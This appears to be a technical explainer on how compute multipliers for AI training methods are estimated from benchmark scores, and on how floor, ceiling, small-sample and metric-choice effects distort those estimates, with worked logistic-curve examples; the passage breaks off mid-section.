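# Floor, ceiling and small-sample effects in compute multipliers estimated from benchmarks

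## What a compute multiplier is and how it is read from benchmark scores

A compute multiplier, also called compute-equivalent gain, measures how much better one way of training an AI model is than another. It is the factor by which the older method's training compute would have to grow to match the newer method's score. If the older method needs five units of compute to reach a score that the newer method reaches with one, the multiplier is 5. Researchers can use it to compare very different changes, such as a new architecture, cleaner data or a better optimiser, on one scale, and to separate progress due to better methods from progress due to more hardware.

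Most single changes yield small multipliers. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Josephson's team measured multipliers by training a scaled-down version of GPT-2, an early language model, with and without particular changes, then working out how much more compute the unchanged version would have needed to predict text equally well. Three changes together gave a multiplier of about 3.5. Outsiders cannot run that experiment on the largest models, so they estimate multipliers from published benchmark scores (the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test).

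### What counts as training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes this total from hardware capacity, the number of operations the chips can perform per second. A compute multiplier compares training compute totals. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text. When a developer keeps the parameter and token counts private, analysts instead multiply chip-hours by chip speed.

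By convention, the count covers only the final training run, not the experiments that came before it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, follows this convention in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It also raises the harder question of whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

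The multiplier can depend heavily on which training runs are counted. DistilBERT is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, BERT. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. Counting only DistilBERT's run gives a multiplier of about 1/0.03, or 33 (strictly a little less, since the two models are not quite equal). Counting BERT's run as well gives 1/1.03, which is slightly below 1, so there is no saving.

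Even when the boundary is settled, compute totals are often rough. Epoch AI's database *Large scale AI models* labels its compute figures as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. The multiplier is inversely proportional to the new model's compute, so if the true compute is three times the estimate, the true multiplier is a third of the one reported.

### The reference curve and the horizontal shift

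A model ladder is a series of models trained by one recipe, each on more compute than the last. Plotting the benchmark score of each model in the older method's ladder against the logarithm of its training compute gives the reference curve. Equal distances on the logarithmic axis represent equal factors of compute, and a factor of ten, or one unit of log10 compute, is called a decade.

A better method moves the curve to the left along the compute axis. The size of this horizontal shift is the logarithm of the compute multiplier, so a shift of 0.30 decades is a multiplier of 2, and a shift of one decade is a multiplier of 10. Epoch AI multiplies a model's actual compute by the multiplier to get its "effective compute", the amount the old method would have needed for the same result.

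The same improvement can be measured horizontally, as the reduction in compute needed to reach a given score, or vertically, as the increase in score at a given amount of compute. News about a new model usually reports the vertical gain, in percentage points. Converting that gain into a compute multiplier requires the reference curve.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares an old algorithm A with a new one A′ using a function f(C), defined so that A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. A compute multiplier is the value of f at a chosen C. The multiplier is the same at every score only if the two algorithms' curves are parallel, meaning they differ only by a horizontal shift. In the paper's experiments, the multiplier for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, over the older LSTM was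 7.9× at one performance level and 29× at a higher one.

### An example curve

A benchmark score cannot follow a straight line for long because it has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the chance level, the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options and near 0% where the model must write its own answer. The ceiling is the highest score the benchmark allows, which is 100% at most and lower if some answers in the key are wrong.

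The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a common choice for a curve with two such limits. It climbs in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. The worked numbers from here on use this version of it:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 × logistic(2(x − m))

Here x is log10 of training compute and m is the midpoint, the value of x at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling. The floor of 0.25 is the chance level of a four-option test, and the ceiling is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The factor 2 sets how steeply the curve climbs. It is assumed for this example, and steepness varies between real benchmarks.

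| Compute relative to the midpoint | x − m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | −2 | 26.3% |
| 1/10 | −1 | 33.9% |
| about 1/3 | −0.5 | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 62.5% |
| about 3 | 0.5 | 79.8% |
| 10 | 1 | 91.1% |
| 100 | 2 | 98.7% |

Reading a multiplier means running the curve backwards, from a score to a compute. The logit does this. It is the inverse of the logistic function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and it stretches the interval between 0 and 1 into a line without ends. Applied to a score s on the example curve, after rescaling for the floor, it gives

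x = m + ½ × ln((s − 0.25)/(1 − s)).

### The reading, step by step

Suppose the midpoint of the reference curve is at 10²³ FLOP, so that m = 23, and a new model used 5 × 10²² FLOP.

1. Measure the new model's score. Suppose it is 80%.
2. Find the compute at which the reference curve reaches that score. The formula gives x = 23 + ½ × ln(0.55/0.20) = 23.51, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. Divide by the new model's compute. 3.2 × 10²³ over 5 × 10²² is 6.4.

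The compute multiplier is 6.4, so the horizontal shift is log10(6.4), or 0.81 decades. The new model's vertical gain is 28.5 percentage points, measured from the reference curve at 5 × 10²² FLOP, where the old method scores 51.5%.

At ten times the midpoint's compute, the old method already scores 91.1%, so the same shift of 0.81 decades adds only 7 points, bringing the score to 98.0%. Someone comparing the two vertical gains would conclude that the new method loses most of its value at scale, although both gains come from the same multiplier of 6.4. This is the main reason to prefer the horizontal measure.

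The score in step 1 is uncertain because a test is only a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a score of 80% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 76.1% to 83.9%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. On the example curve, the ends of this interval correspond to multipliers of 4.8 and 8.9.

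That is a wide band compared with the gains Amodei describes. From the middle of the example curve, a multiplier of 1.2 raises the score by about 3 points, which is less than a 400-question test's margin of error there, nearly 5 points. A multiplier of 2 raises the score by 11 points and a multiplier of 10 by nearly 29, so both gains would exceed the margin.

### A real reading: gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3

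Epoch AI compares GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. The two used about the same training compute. The benchmark is MMLU, a college-level multiple-choice exam with four options per question.

A rough check supports the claim that gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 used equal compute. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer, or roughly 210,000 hours (7.6 × 10⁸ seconds). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large runs get perhaps 40% of that in practice. This gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP for gpt-oss-20b, or twice as much if the run used 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* places GPT-3 above 10²³ FLOP. The two are equal within the accuracy of such estimates.

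When both models used the same compute, the multiplier in step 3 is the compute at which the reference curve reaches the new model's score, divided by GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI bases its curve on the pre-training compute and MMLU scores of OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training (training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers). From this it derives an improvement of about 2 to 5 times a year. Over the five years between the models, that compounds to a multiplier between 2⁵ = 32 and 5⁵ = 3,125.

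Two things may bias this multiplier. The GPT models after GPT-3 presumably had better recipes as well as more compute, so the curve through them is not a clean model ladder. It probably climbs faster than it would have with GPT-3's recipe alone, which makes the multiplier too small. Reasoning has the opposite effect, because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model whose MMLU score depends on how long it reasons. OpenAI reports 80.4% at the low setting and 85.3% at the high one, with the same training compute. If MMLU followed the example curve, choosing the high setting over the low one would raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.5.

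### A multiplier and a yearly rate

The result for gpt-oss-20b is a rate, and a rate is a different quantity from a multiplier. A multiplier M compares two methods and has no time in it. A yearly rate r spreads M over the T years between them:

r = M^(1/T), and in the other direction M = r^T.

Some authors prefer the halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given score falls by half. For a rate of r× a year, it equals 12 × ln 2 / ln r. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* restates a rate of 3× a year as a halving time of 7½ months.

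Converting a multiplier to a yearly rate shrinks errors over long intervals and inflates them over short ones. Over five years, the factor of 1.5 from the reasoning setting changes the yearly rate by a factor of only 1.09. Epoch AI gives a short-interval example as a warning. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This is an unremarkable multiplier of 5, but it converts to a yearly rate of 5¹², or 244 million.

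Some gains come in a single step, so their annual rate depends on the period over which they are averaged. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold for the same performance. Its illustrative costs are $200 million for pre-training and $2 million for later training under the old approach, against $20 million and $2 million under the new one, so the multiplier for the whole run is 202/22, or about 9. This gain came mostly around late 2024. It works out to about 9× a year if averaged over one year, but 2.1× a year if averaged over three.

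Converting a yearly rate into a multiplier helps check whether the rate is plausible. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess for recent progress is around 10× a year. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, imply a multiplier of about a million. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models have such similar architectures, and he suspects that much of the improvement came from better training data. A multiplier estimated from benchmark scores includes the effects of both algorithms and training data.

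Data is also one reason why multipliers might really differ between benchmarks. A recipe with more mathematical text could have a multiplier of 10× on a mathematics test and bring almost no gain on a history test. But estimates from a single test are also uncertain. In the example curve, a 400-question test was consistent with any multiplier from 4.8× to 8.9× for one pair of models, without counting uncertainty about the curve's shape or the compute estimates. The error bars on published yearly rates run from about 1.1× to 300×. A difference in multipliers between benchmarks may therefore reflect a real difference in gains or only error in the estimates.

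## Checking that scores are far enough from chance and from the maximum

The size of that error depends first on where the scores lie on the reference curve. In the middle, a percentage point of score corresponds to a small change in compute. Close to chance or to the maximum, the curve is nearly flat, so a percentage point can correspond to a several-fold change, and very different models can get the same score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for each end. GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both score near the maximum on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

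### The error formula

Over a short stretch the reference curve is close to a straight line. Its steepness there is the local slope, the number of points the score rises per decade of compute. Dividing by it turns an error in points into an error in decades:

error of the shift = error of the score / local slope

Statisticians call this the delta method. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* (Ritz, Baty and colleagues, 2015) applies it to a problem of the same form, where toxicologists measure an effect and work back to the dose that produces it. The compute multiplier corresponds to relative potency, the ratio of the doses at which two substances have the same effect.

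On a logistic curve the local slope depends only on the score's position between floor and ceiling, which runs from 0 to 1:

p = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The derivative of logistic(z) is logistic(z) × (1 − logistic(z)). On the example curve this gives

local slope = 2 × 0.75 × p(1 − p) = 1.5 × p(1 − p).

Halfway between the floor and the ceiling, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and the slope is 37.5 points per decade. The slope is only 5.8 points per decade at p = 0.04 or p = 0.96, and it is zero at the floor and the ceiling. The error formula divides by the slope, so the error of the shift grows without limit as the score approaches either one. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) derives the same p(1 − p) factor for scores that rise with the logarithm of time.

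The table shows the formula's results for three scores on a test of 1,000 independent questions. The intervals are calculated as if the reference curve were exact and include only the noise from the choice of questions, so real intervals are wider.

| Score | p | Local slope (points per decade) | Standard error (points) | 95% factor from the formula | 95% factor from inverting the score interval |
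|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 0.04 | 5.8 | 1.42 | 3.0 each way | 21 down, 2.2 up |
| 62.5% | 0.50 | 37.5 | 1.53 | 1.2 each way | 1.2 each way |
| 97% | 0.96 | 5.8 | 0.54 | 1.5 each way | 1.4 down, 1.7 up |

At a score of 62.5%, the standard error of the shift is 1.53/37.5 = 0.041 decades, so the 95% interval extends 0.080 decades, or a factor of 10^0.080 = 1.2, to either side. A multiplier of 5 would have an interval from about 4.2 to 6.0.

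At 28% the same steps give a factor of 3 each way, but the formula is misleading here because it assumes a slope of 5.8 points per decade across the whole interval. The real slope keeps falling as scores approach chance. It is safer to use the reference curve to find the compute for both ends of the score interval, 25.2% and 30.8%. The old method needs 2.2 times as much compute to reach 30.8% as to reach 28%, and about a twentieth as much to reach 25.2%. So the data nearly rule out a multiplier three times the estimate but are compatible with one ten times smaller.

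With 500 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 28% runs from 24.1% to 31.9%. Its lower end is below chance, where the curve has no corresponding compute, so the multiplier has no lower bound. The result is compatible with a model that guesses every answer. The benchmark would need at least about 860 questions for the interval to stay above chance.

### Why guessing makes the floor worse than the ceiling

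The local slope is the same at 28% and at 97%, so the difference between the two rows comes from the noise. Random guessing gets about 250 of 1,000 four-option questions right, with a standard error of about 14. A model that scores 28% has only 30 more correct answers than guessing would give, and luck alone can produce or hide half of those. At 97%, luck matters less because the standard error on the 30 wrong answers is only about 5.

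Tests on which the model must write its own answer avoid most of this problem, because their floor is near 0% and the noise also shrinks as scores approach it. On a free-answer version of the example curve, score = logistic(2(x − m)), a model that solves 40 of 1,000 questions has p = 0.04. A score of 28% on the four-option test gives the same p, but the 95% factor is 1.4 on the free-answer test and 3 on the four-option test. The four-option test would need about 9,300 questions to match the free-answer test's precision.

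When a model solves only a small share of a free-answer test, the precision depends almost entirely on k, the number of questions it solves. Ten solved questions give about the same precision on a test of 300 questions as on a test of 3,000. The noise in k is about √k, and on this curve k rises by about 2k per decade of compute, so the standard error of the shift is about 1/(2√k) decades. A hundred solved questions give a 95% factor of 1.25, ten give a factor of 2 and four give a factor of 3.

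The same expression applies near a ceiling of 100%, with k as the number of wrong answers, which is very small for some current scores. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard four-option science questions. The company Artificial Analysis tests AI models, and its leaderboard, *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, lists a top score of 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers. If GPQA followed the example curve, the 95% interval for the equivalent compute would run from about half the estimate to more than four times the estimate.

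### When a model solves nothing

A score of zero on a free-answer test gives no estimate, since the logit of 0 is minus infinity, but it does give an upper bound on the true score. A model whose true score is s fails all n questions with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when s is about 3/n. Zero out of 300 therefore rules out true scores above 1%, with 95% confidence.

On the free-answer curve, the old method reaches 1% with about 1/200 of the midpoint's compute. If the midpoint is at 10²⁵ FLOP, the old method needs 5 × 10²² FLOP to reach 1%, so a new model that used 10²² FLOP has a multiplier of at most 5. The result gives no lower bound on the multiplier.

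Models can easily score zero on the hardest tests. In its FrontierMath Erdős evaluation, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt at each open mathematics problem in a set, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

Replacing a zero with a small number allows the calculation to go on, but the result then depends on that number, which the data do not determine. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models design and interpret machine-learning experiments, does this in one of its measures, a geometric mean of scores over eight tasks. The scores are scaled so that a deliberately weak baseline gets 0 and the best human expert gets 1. For a task on which no run beats the weak baseline, TasteVal enters 0.01. Entering 0.001 instead would lower a model's mean by a quarter for each such task.

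### When the ceiling or the floor is itself uncertain

The small sampling error near 100% is of little use if the ceiling is somewhere else. Suppose 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, and a perfect model always gives the right answer. Its score is 97%. With a general floor and ceiling, the reading from the example curve becomes

x = m + ½ × ln((score − floor)/(ceiling − score)),

and at a score of 97% the denominator is zero. Every sufficiently large model trained by the old recipe would score about 97%, so a new model at 97% has no defined equivalent compute.

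The choice of ceiling affects estimates even at scores well below it. Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 97%, with the midpoint and steepness held fixed, multiplies the equivalent compute by 1.1 at a score of 62.5%, by 1.2 at 80% and by 2.9 at 95%. Lowering it to only 99% multiplies the equivalent compute by 1.6 at a score of 97%, which is more than the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Standard software may leave uncertainty about the ceiling out of its error estimates. For example, the R package that Ritz and colleagues describe did not include uncertainty in the curve's limits when calculating the error of the estimated dose.

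Answer keys do contain errors on this scale. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested several leading models on fifteen benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, they found 26 badly written questions and one wrong answer, 9% in all (their introduction gives 5%). The true share may be higher, because they did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key.

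Subtracting the flawed share from 100% gives a pessimistic estimate of the ceiling. Leading models scored around 95% on GSM8K, above the 91% this subtraction gives, so they must have matched the key on some flawed questions. A badly written question often has an answer that most readers would guess was intended, and a model can guess it too. On that sample, the ceiling for an honest model is between 91% and 100%.

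A more direct estimate uses the answers of many models to each question. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted a separate logistic curve to each of about 19,000 questions, using 114 models. Each curve has an upper limit, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. This limit was close to 1 for most questions and close to chance for mislabelled ones. Averaging the limits over a benchmark's questions would give its ceiling. But the individual limits are unreliable. One mislabelled question got a limit of 0.73, and a low limit can also mean that a question is still too hard for every model in the sample. Land and Bikel got better results by comparing how well limits of 0 and 1 fit the answers to each question. Of the 200 questions this comparison flagged most strongly, another language model judged 95% to be mislabelled.

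A model can also exceed the ceiling if it has learned the errors in the answer key. Land and Bikel found that one model, trained to rate other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 38% for its peers. They could not tell whether it had seen the test data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. In either case, an analyst could infer little about equivalent compute from its score.

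*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses the highest score that any model has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, which is reasonable for judging whether a benchmark can still separate the leading models. It would be a bad choice for estimating a compute multiplier, because the best model would always be exactly at the ceiling and its equivalent compute would be infinite.

Correcting a benchmark also changes its maximum achievable score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A score from the new version does not belong on a reference curve built from scores on the old one.

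The floor of a multiple-choice test can differ from the chance score of 1/4 or 1/5. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) reports unusually high guessing rates for many benchmark questions, typically because the format gives clues to the answer. Land and Bikel note that the floor can also be below chance when most models choose the same wrong option. On the example curve, a floor of 27% instead of 25% would lower the reading at a score of 28% by a factor of 3.5 and the reading at 62.5% by a factor of less than 1.1.

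### The bias from keeping only models that beat chance

Dropping weak models that do not score significantly above chance tends to keep the lucky ones. Suppose a large group of models all have a true score of 26% on a four-option test of 1,000 questions. A model needs 27.3% to beat chance at the usual 5% level. About 18% of the group reach that score by luck, and their average score is 28.0%. On the example curve, using 28.0% instead of 26% inflates the equivalent compute, and therefore the multiplier, by a factor of 3.7.

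If the filter is applied to the old method's model ladder, the bias is reversed. The small models that pass make the old method look better at low compute than it was, so the reference curve starts too high and rises too slowly. A weak new model then gets too small a multiplier. Filtering both groups cancels the bias only if luck affects the scores in both to a similar degree.

Keeping every model can also cause problems. Ho and colleagues fitted logistic curves to 38 benchmarks and suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because most of the scores there came from the flat part of the curve. But filtering models by their measured scores makes this problem harder to see without fixing it. It is better to select models by something other than those scores, such as a compute threshold fixed in advance. If only the benchmark is available, half of its questions can be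 used to select the models and the other half to score them, so that luck on the first half does not carry over to the second. The scores will be noisier, since each is based on half as many questions.

### A rule for the usable range

Some authors mark off a fixed margin at each end of the scale. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), for example, shades scores within 5 points of 0% and 100% on its fitted curves. For a compute multiplier estimated from a multiple-choice test, the lower margin has to start from chance, not 0%. A fixed margin also ignores the number of questions. If chance is 25%, a score of 30% is 5 points above it, but with 100 questions the score's 95% interval still includes 25%.

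A rule based on the error of the multiplier avoids both. Put the two ends of the 95% score interval through the reference curve, and call the score usable if neither end changes the multiplier by more than a factor of 2. The factor is a matter of choice. Two is lenient, given that many real multipliers are themselves below 2, and an analyst who wants to detect gains of that size needs a stricter limit. On the example curve, the rule gives these ranges:

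| Number of four-option questions | Lowest usable score | Highest usable score, ceiling 100% | Highest usable score, ceiling 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 43% | 90% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 98% | 93.5% |
| 5,000 | 28% | 99.6% | 95.7% |

If the maximum score is 100%, a model must get at least about 20 questions wrong for its score to be far enough from the maximum, whatever the size of the test. On a free-answer test, it must also get at least about 20 right to be far enough from chance. GPT-6 Astra got only seven questions wrong on GPQA Diamond, so its score is much too close to the maximum.

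These numbers depend on how steep the curve is. If the score climbed half as steeply with compute, every error in decades would double, and a factor of 2 would become a factor of 4, so anyone who applies the rule should use the slope of the benchmark at hand. Where results for single questions are available, the test information function serves the same purpose. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) plots it for several benchmarks to show how precisely each one measures ability at each ability level. For a test of identical questions, it equals the square of the ratio of the local slope to the standard error of the score, so it is high where the error of the shift is small.

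If the new model scores higher than every model on the old method's ladder, the multiplier rests on an extrapolation of the curve, even if the score is far from the ceiling. Jaffe and Sherburn encountered this problem with a different kind of compute multiplier, which compares the computing time that AI models and human experts use on experiments to reach the same result. All models that score below the experts' first submission on a task get the same multiplier on that task. If a model beats the experts' best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it passed that score, not on how far it went beyond. They therefore compare weak and strong models with different references, and link the references only through models whose multipliers lie between 0.05 and 3. Widening that range to 0.02–5 changed their main result little, raising the median estimate of the multiplier's doubling time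 from 2.7 to 3.0 months.

### Reporting a bound

A score outside the usable range is still informative and should be reported as a bound, which is a minimum near the ceiling and a maximum near the floor. Because the bound is one-sided, the 95% limit of the score is 1.645 standard errors from the measured value instead of 1.96.

Suppose a new model used 5 × 10²³ FLOP and scored 97% on 1,000 questions from a benchmark whose ceiling might be anywhere from 97% to 100%. The midpoint of the reference curve is again at 10²³ FLOP.

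1. The lower limit of the score is 97 − 1.645 × 0.54 = 96.1%.
2. Read this limit with the ceiling at 100%. Any lower ceiling would give a larger equivalent compute, so 100% is the cautious choice. The old method reaches 96.1% at 28 times the midpoint's compute, or 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
3. Divide by the new model's compute. The multiplier is at least 5.7.

For scores near the floor, the steps are the same but use the upper limit of the score and the lowest plausible floor. A model that used 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and scored 28% on 500 four-option questions has an upper limit of 31.3%. The old method reaches 31.3% at 6.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the multiplier is at most 3.2. The point estimate would have been 1.3, a small gain, but the data are also compatible with the new method being far worse than the old one.

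Navabi and Takoudis (2026) take a similar approach to flat curves in chemistry. In *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves*, they estimate how much input brings a process to 95% of its maximum. Because the curve is nearly flat there, they conclude that no method can determine this amount precisely, so they report a quantile of the estimate and the probability that it falls short.

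A paper that publishes a bound should also report the score, the number of questions, and the floor and ceiling used to calculate the bound, so that others can recalculate it if someone corrects the answer key. Later comparisons should keep the words "at least" or "at most". An average that treats "at least 5.7" as 5.7 will be too low, and a table that omits the words will show differences between benchmarks that are due only to where each one reaches its floor or ceiling.

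## Choosing between accuracy, answer probability and loss

When models score near chance or near the maximum, accuracy may give only a bound on the compute multiplier, but other metrics can still separate the models. One is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer on the same questions. Another is the loss, which needs no questions because it measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, averaged over the text.

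Accuracy, answer probability and loss can give exactly the same compute multiplier even when their curves for the same models look very different. For example, accuracy may stay flat over a wide range of compute and then jump, while loss falls smoothly throughout.

### When the choice of metric makes no difference

Let A(C) be the expected score on one metric at training compute C, meaning the score without noise. Suppose a second metric B is a fixed increasing function g of A, and the function is the same for both methods. If a new model trained with compute C has a multiplier of M on metric A, then

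A_old(M × C) = A_new(C), and therefore

B_old(M × C) = g(A_old(M × C)) = g(A_new(C)) = B_new(C).

The first line defines the multiplier on A, and the second defines the multiplier on B with the same M. The proof also works if g always decreases. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two give the same multiplier. Accuracy also gives the same multiplier before and after rescaling for chance.

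The reference curve must rise with compute along its whole length, or several values of M could satisfy the equation. A clean model ladder usually produces such a curve, but a mixed collection of models may not. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed scores from several thousand models. Among base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, those with more compute often scored lower than those with less.

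Exact match is a good test of the result because it distorts the curve so much. It gives a point only if every token of the answer is correct. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it scores 0.5⁵ = 3% on five-token answers. At 90% per token, it scores 0.9⁵ = 59%.

Suppose the old method's per-token accuracy follows the free-answer curve, logistic(2(x − m)), and reaches 50% at the midpoint. A new model with the same compute reaches 90%. The old method would need ½ × ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.10 more decades of compute to match it, so the multiplier is 12.5. With exact match, the new model scores 59% and the old one 3%. The old method reaches 59% when its per-token accuracy is 90%, which again takes 12.5 times the compute. Switching to exact match therefore increases the gain in score from 40 points to 56 but doesn't change the multiplier.

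### The debate about emergent abilities

Sudden jumps in benchmark scores led to a long dispute about whether large models acquire abilities abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, which means nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. The exact-match score is the probability of getting each token right, raised to the power of the answer's length. If that probability rises smoothly with scale, the score stays near zero before climbing steeply. They tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, and exact match showed a jump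 for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Finally, they produced similar jumps in image models by choosing metrics with a threshold.

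They claim only that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts, not that emergence is impossible, and they acknowledge that what people want from a model may itself have a threshold. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes that the abilities "evaporate" under another metric. It also objects that the BIG-Bench analysis counted a case as emergent only above a very strict cutoff. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

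Whether a jump in accuracy comes from the metric or the ability matters much less for a compute multiplier than for a forecast. If exact match causes the jump, the invariance result applies and the horizontal shift is unaffected. If the ability really appears abruptly, the multiplier still measures how much less compute the new method needs to reach it. In both cases, the multiplier is hard to estimate from the flat part of the curve before the jump, where models may score only zeros on a test of ordinary size.

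### How much information pass/fail scoring loses

The invariance result applies to expected scores, but measured scores also contain noise. Exact match records a single pass or fail for five tokens, so it discards information about partly correct answers. For the example curve, the last column of the table shows how many times more questions exact match needs than counting correct tokens to estimate the multiplier with the same error.

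| x − m | Per-token accuracy | Exact match, five tokens | Questions needed with exact match, relative to counting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 27% | 0.14% | 52 times |
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% | 6.2 times |
| 0.5 | 73% | 21% | 2.1 times |
| 1 | 88% | 53% | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 | 95% | 78% | 1.1 times |

These factors come from applying the error formula to each metric with its own slope and noise. With 400 questions and a per-token accuracy of 50%, the 95% factor for the multiplier is 1.11 if the analyst scores each token separately and 1.29 with exact match. The factors assume that errors within an answer are independent. In practice, one wrong token often leads to others, so five tokens from one answer provide less information than five separate questions, and scoring tokens separately has a smaller advantage. For strong models, the advantage is small even if errors are independent.

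Experiments with real models show the same pattern. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They measured how often small models correctly predicted which of two collections would give higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, small models' accuracy predicted the winner barely better than chance, while the probability they assigned to the correct answer predicted it about 80% of the time. Answer probability was also the better predictor on five of ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

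Answer probability lost its advantage as the models grew. Over the last factor of ten in compute before the target size, accuracy tended to become the better predictor, and answer probability sometimes predicted less well than it had with less compute. On two mathematics benchmarks, answer probability never predicted accuracy much better than chance.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared the metrics on 30 benchmarks. They defined signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise as the variation between the last checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run, both divided by the average score. They replaced accuracy or the pass rate with bits per byte, a form of loss measured on the correct answers. The ratio of signal to noise rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on the word problems of GSM8K, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP. With bits per byte,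 small models also predicted the ranking of larger ones better on 90% of the benchmarks, and the error in extrapolating scores to a larger model fell on 73%.

Neither group calculated compute multipliers. But a multiplier's error is also a noise-to-signal ratio, where the signal is the local slope, so continuous metrics probably reduce this error too, at least for weak models.

Loss can reveal gains that accuracy would miss. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tested a small change to how a transformer represents the positions of words. It trained models at five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters, and estimated the compute multiplier from the loss curves with and without the change. At the largest size, the multiplier was 1.034. On the four-option example curve, a multiplier of that size raises the score by at most about 0.5 points. A test would need about 30,000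 questions for that difference to exceed the 95% margin of error, even with an exact reference curve. At 217 million parameters, the gap in loss was 3 to 7 times the standard deviation between training runs.

### Comparing loss between different tokenisers

Two models can divide the same text into different tokens, and then their losses per token are not comparable. A model with longer tokens has fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Bits per byte corrects for this. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

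bits per byte = (number of tokens / number of bytes) × loss / ln 2,

where a byte is roughly one letter of English text. A model with a loss of 2.0 and four bytes per token uses 0.72 bits per byte. Another with a loss of 2.2 and five bytes per token uses 0.63, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. If the old and new methods share a tokeniser, bits per byte is the loss times a constant, and the multiplier is the same with either.

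### When the new method helps some questions more than others

The fixed relation between metrics can fail when scores are averaged over a benchmark's questions. Suppose an old model gets 70% of tokens right on every question, while a new model with the same compute gets 95% of tokens right on half of the questions and 45% on the rest. Both average 70%, so the compute multiplier estimated from per-token accuracy is 1.

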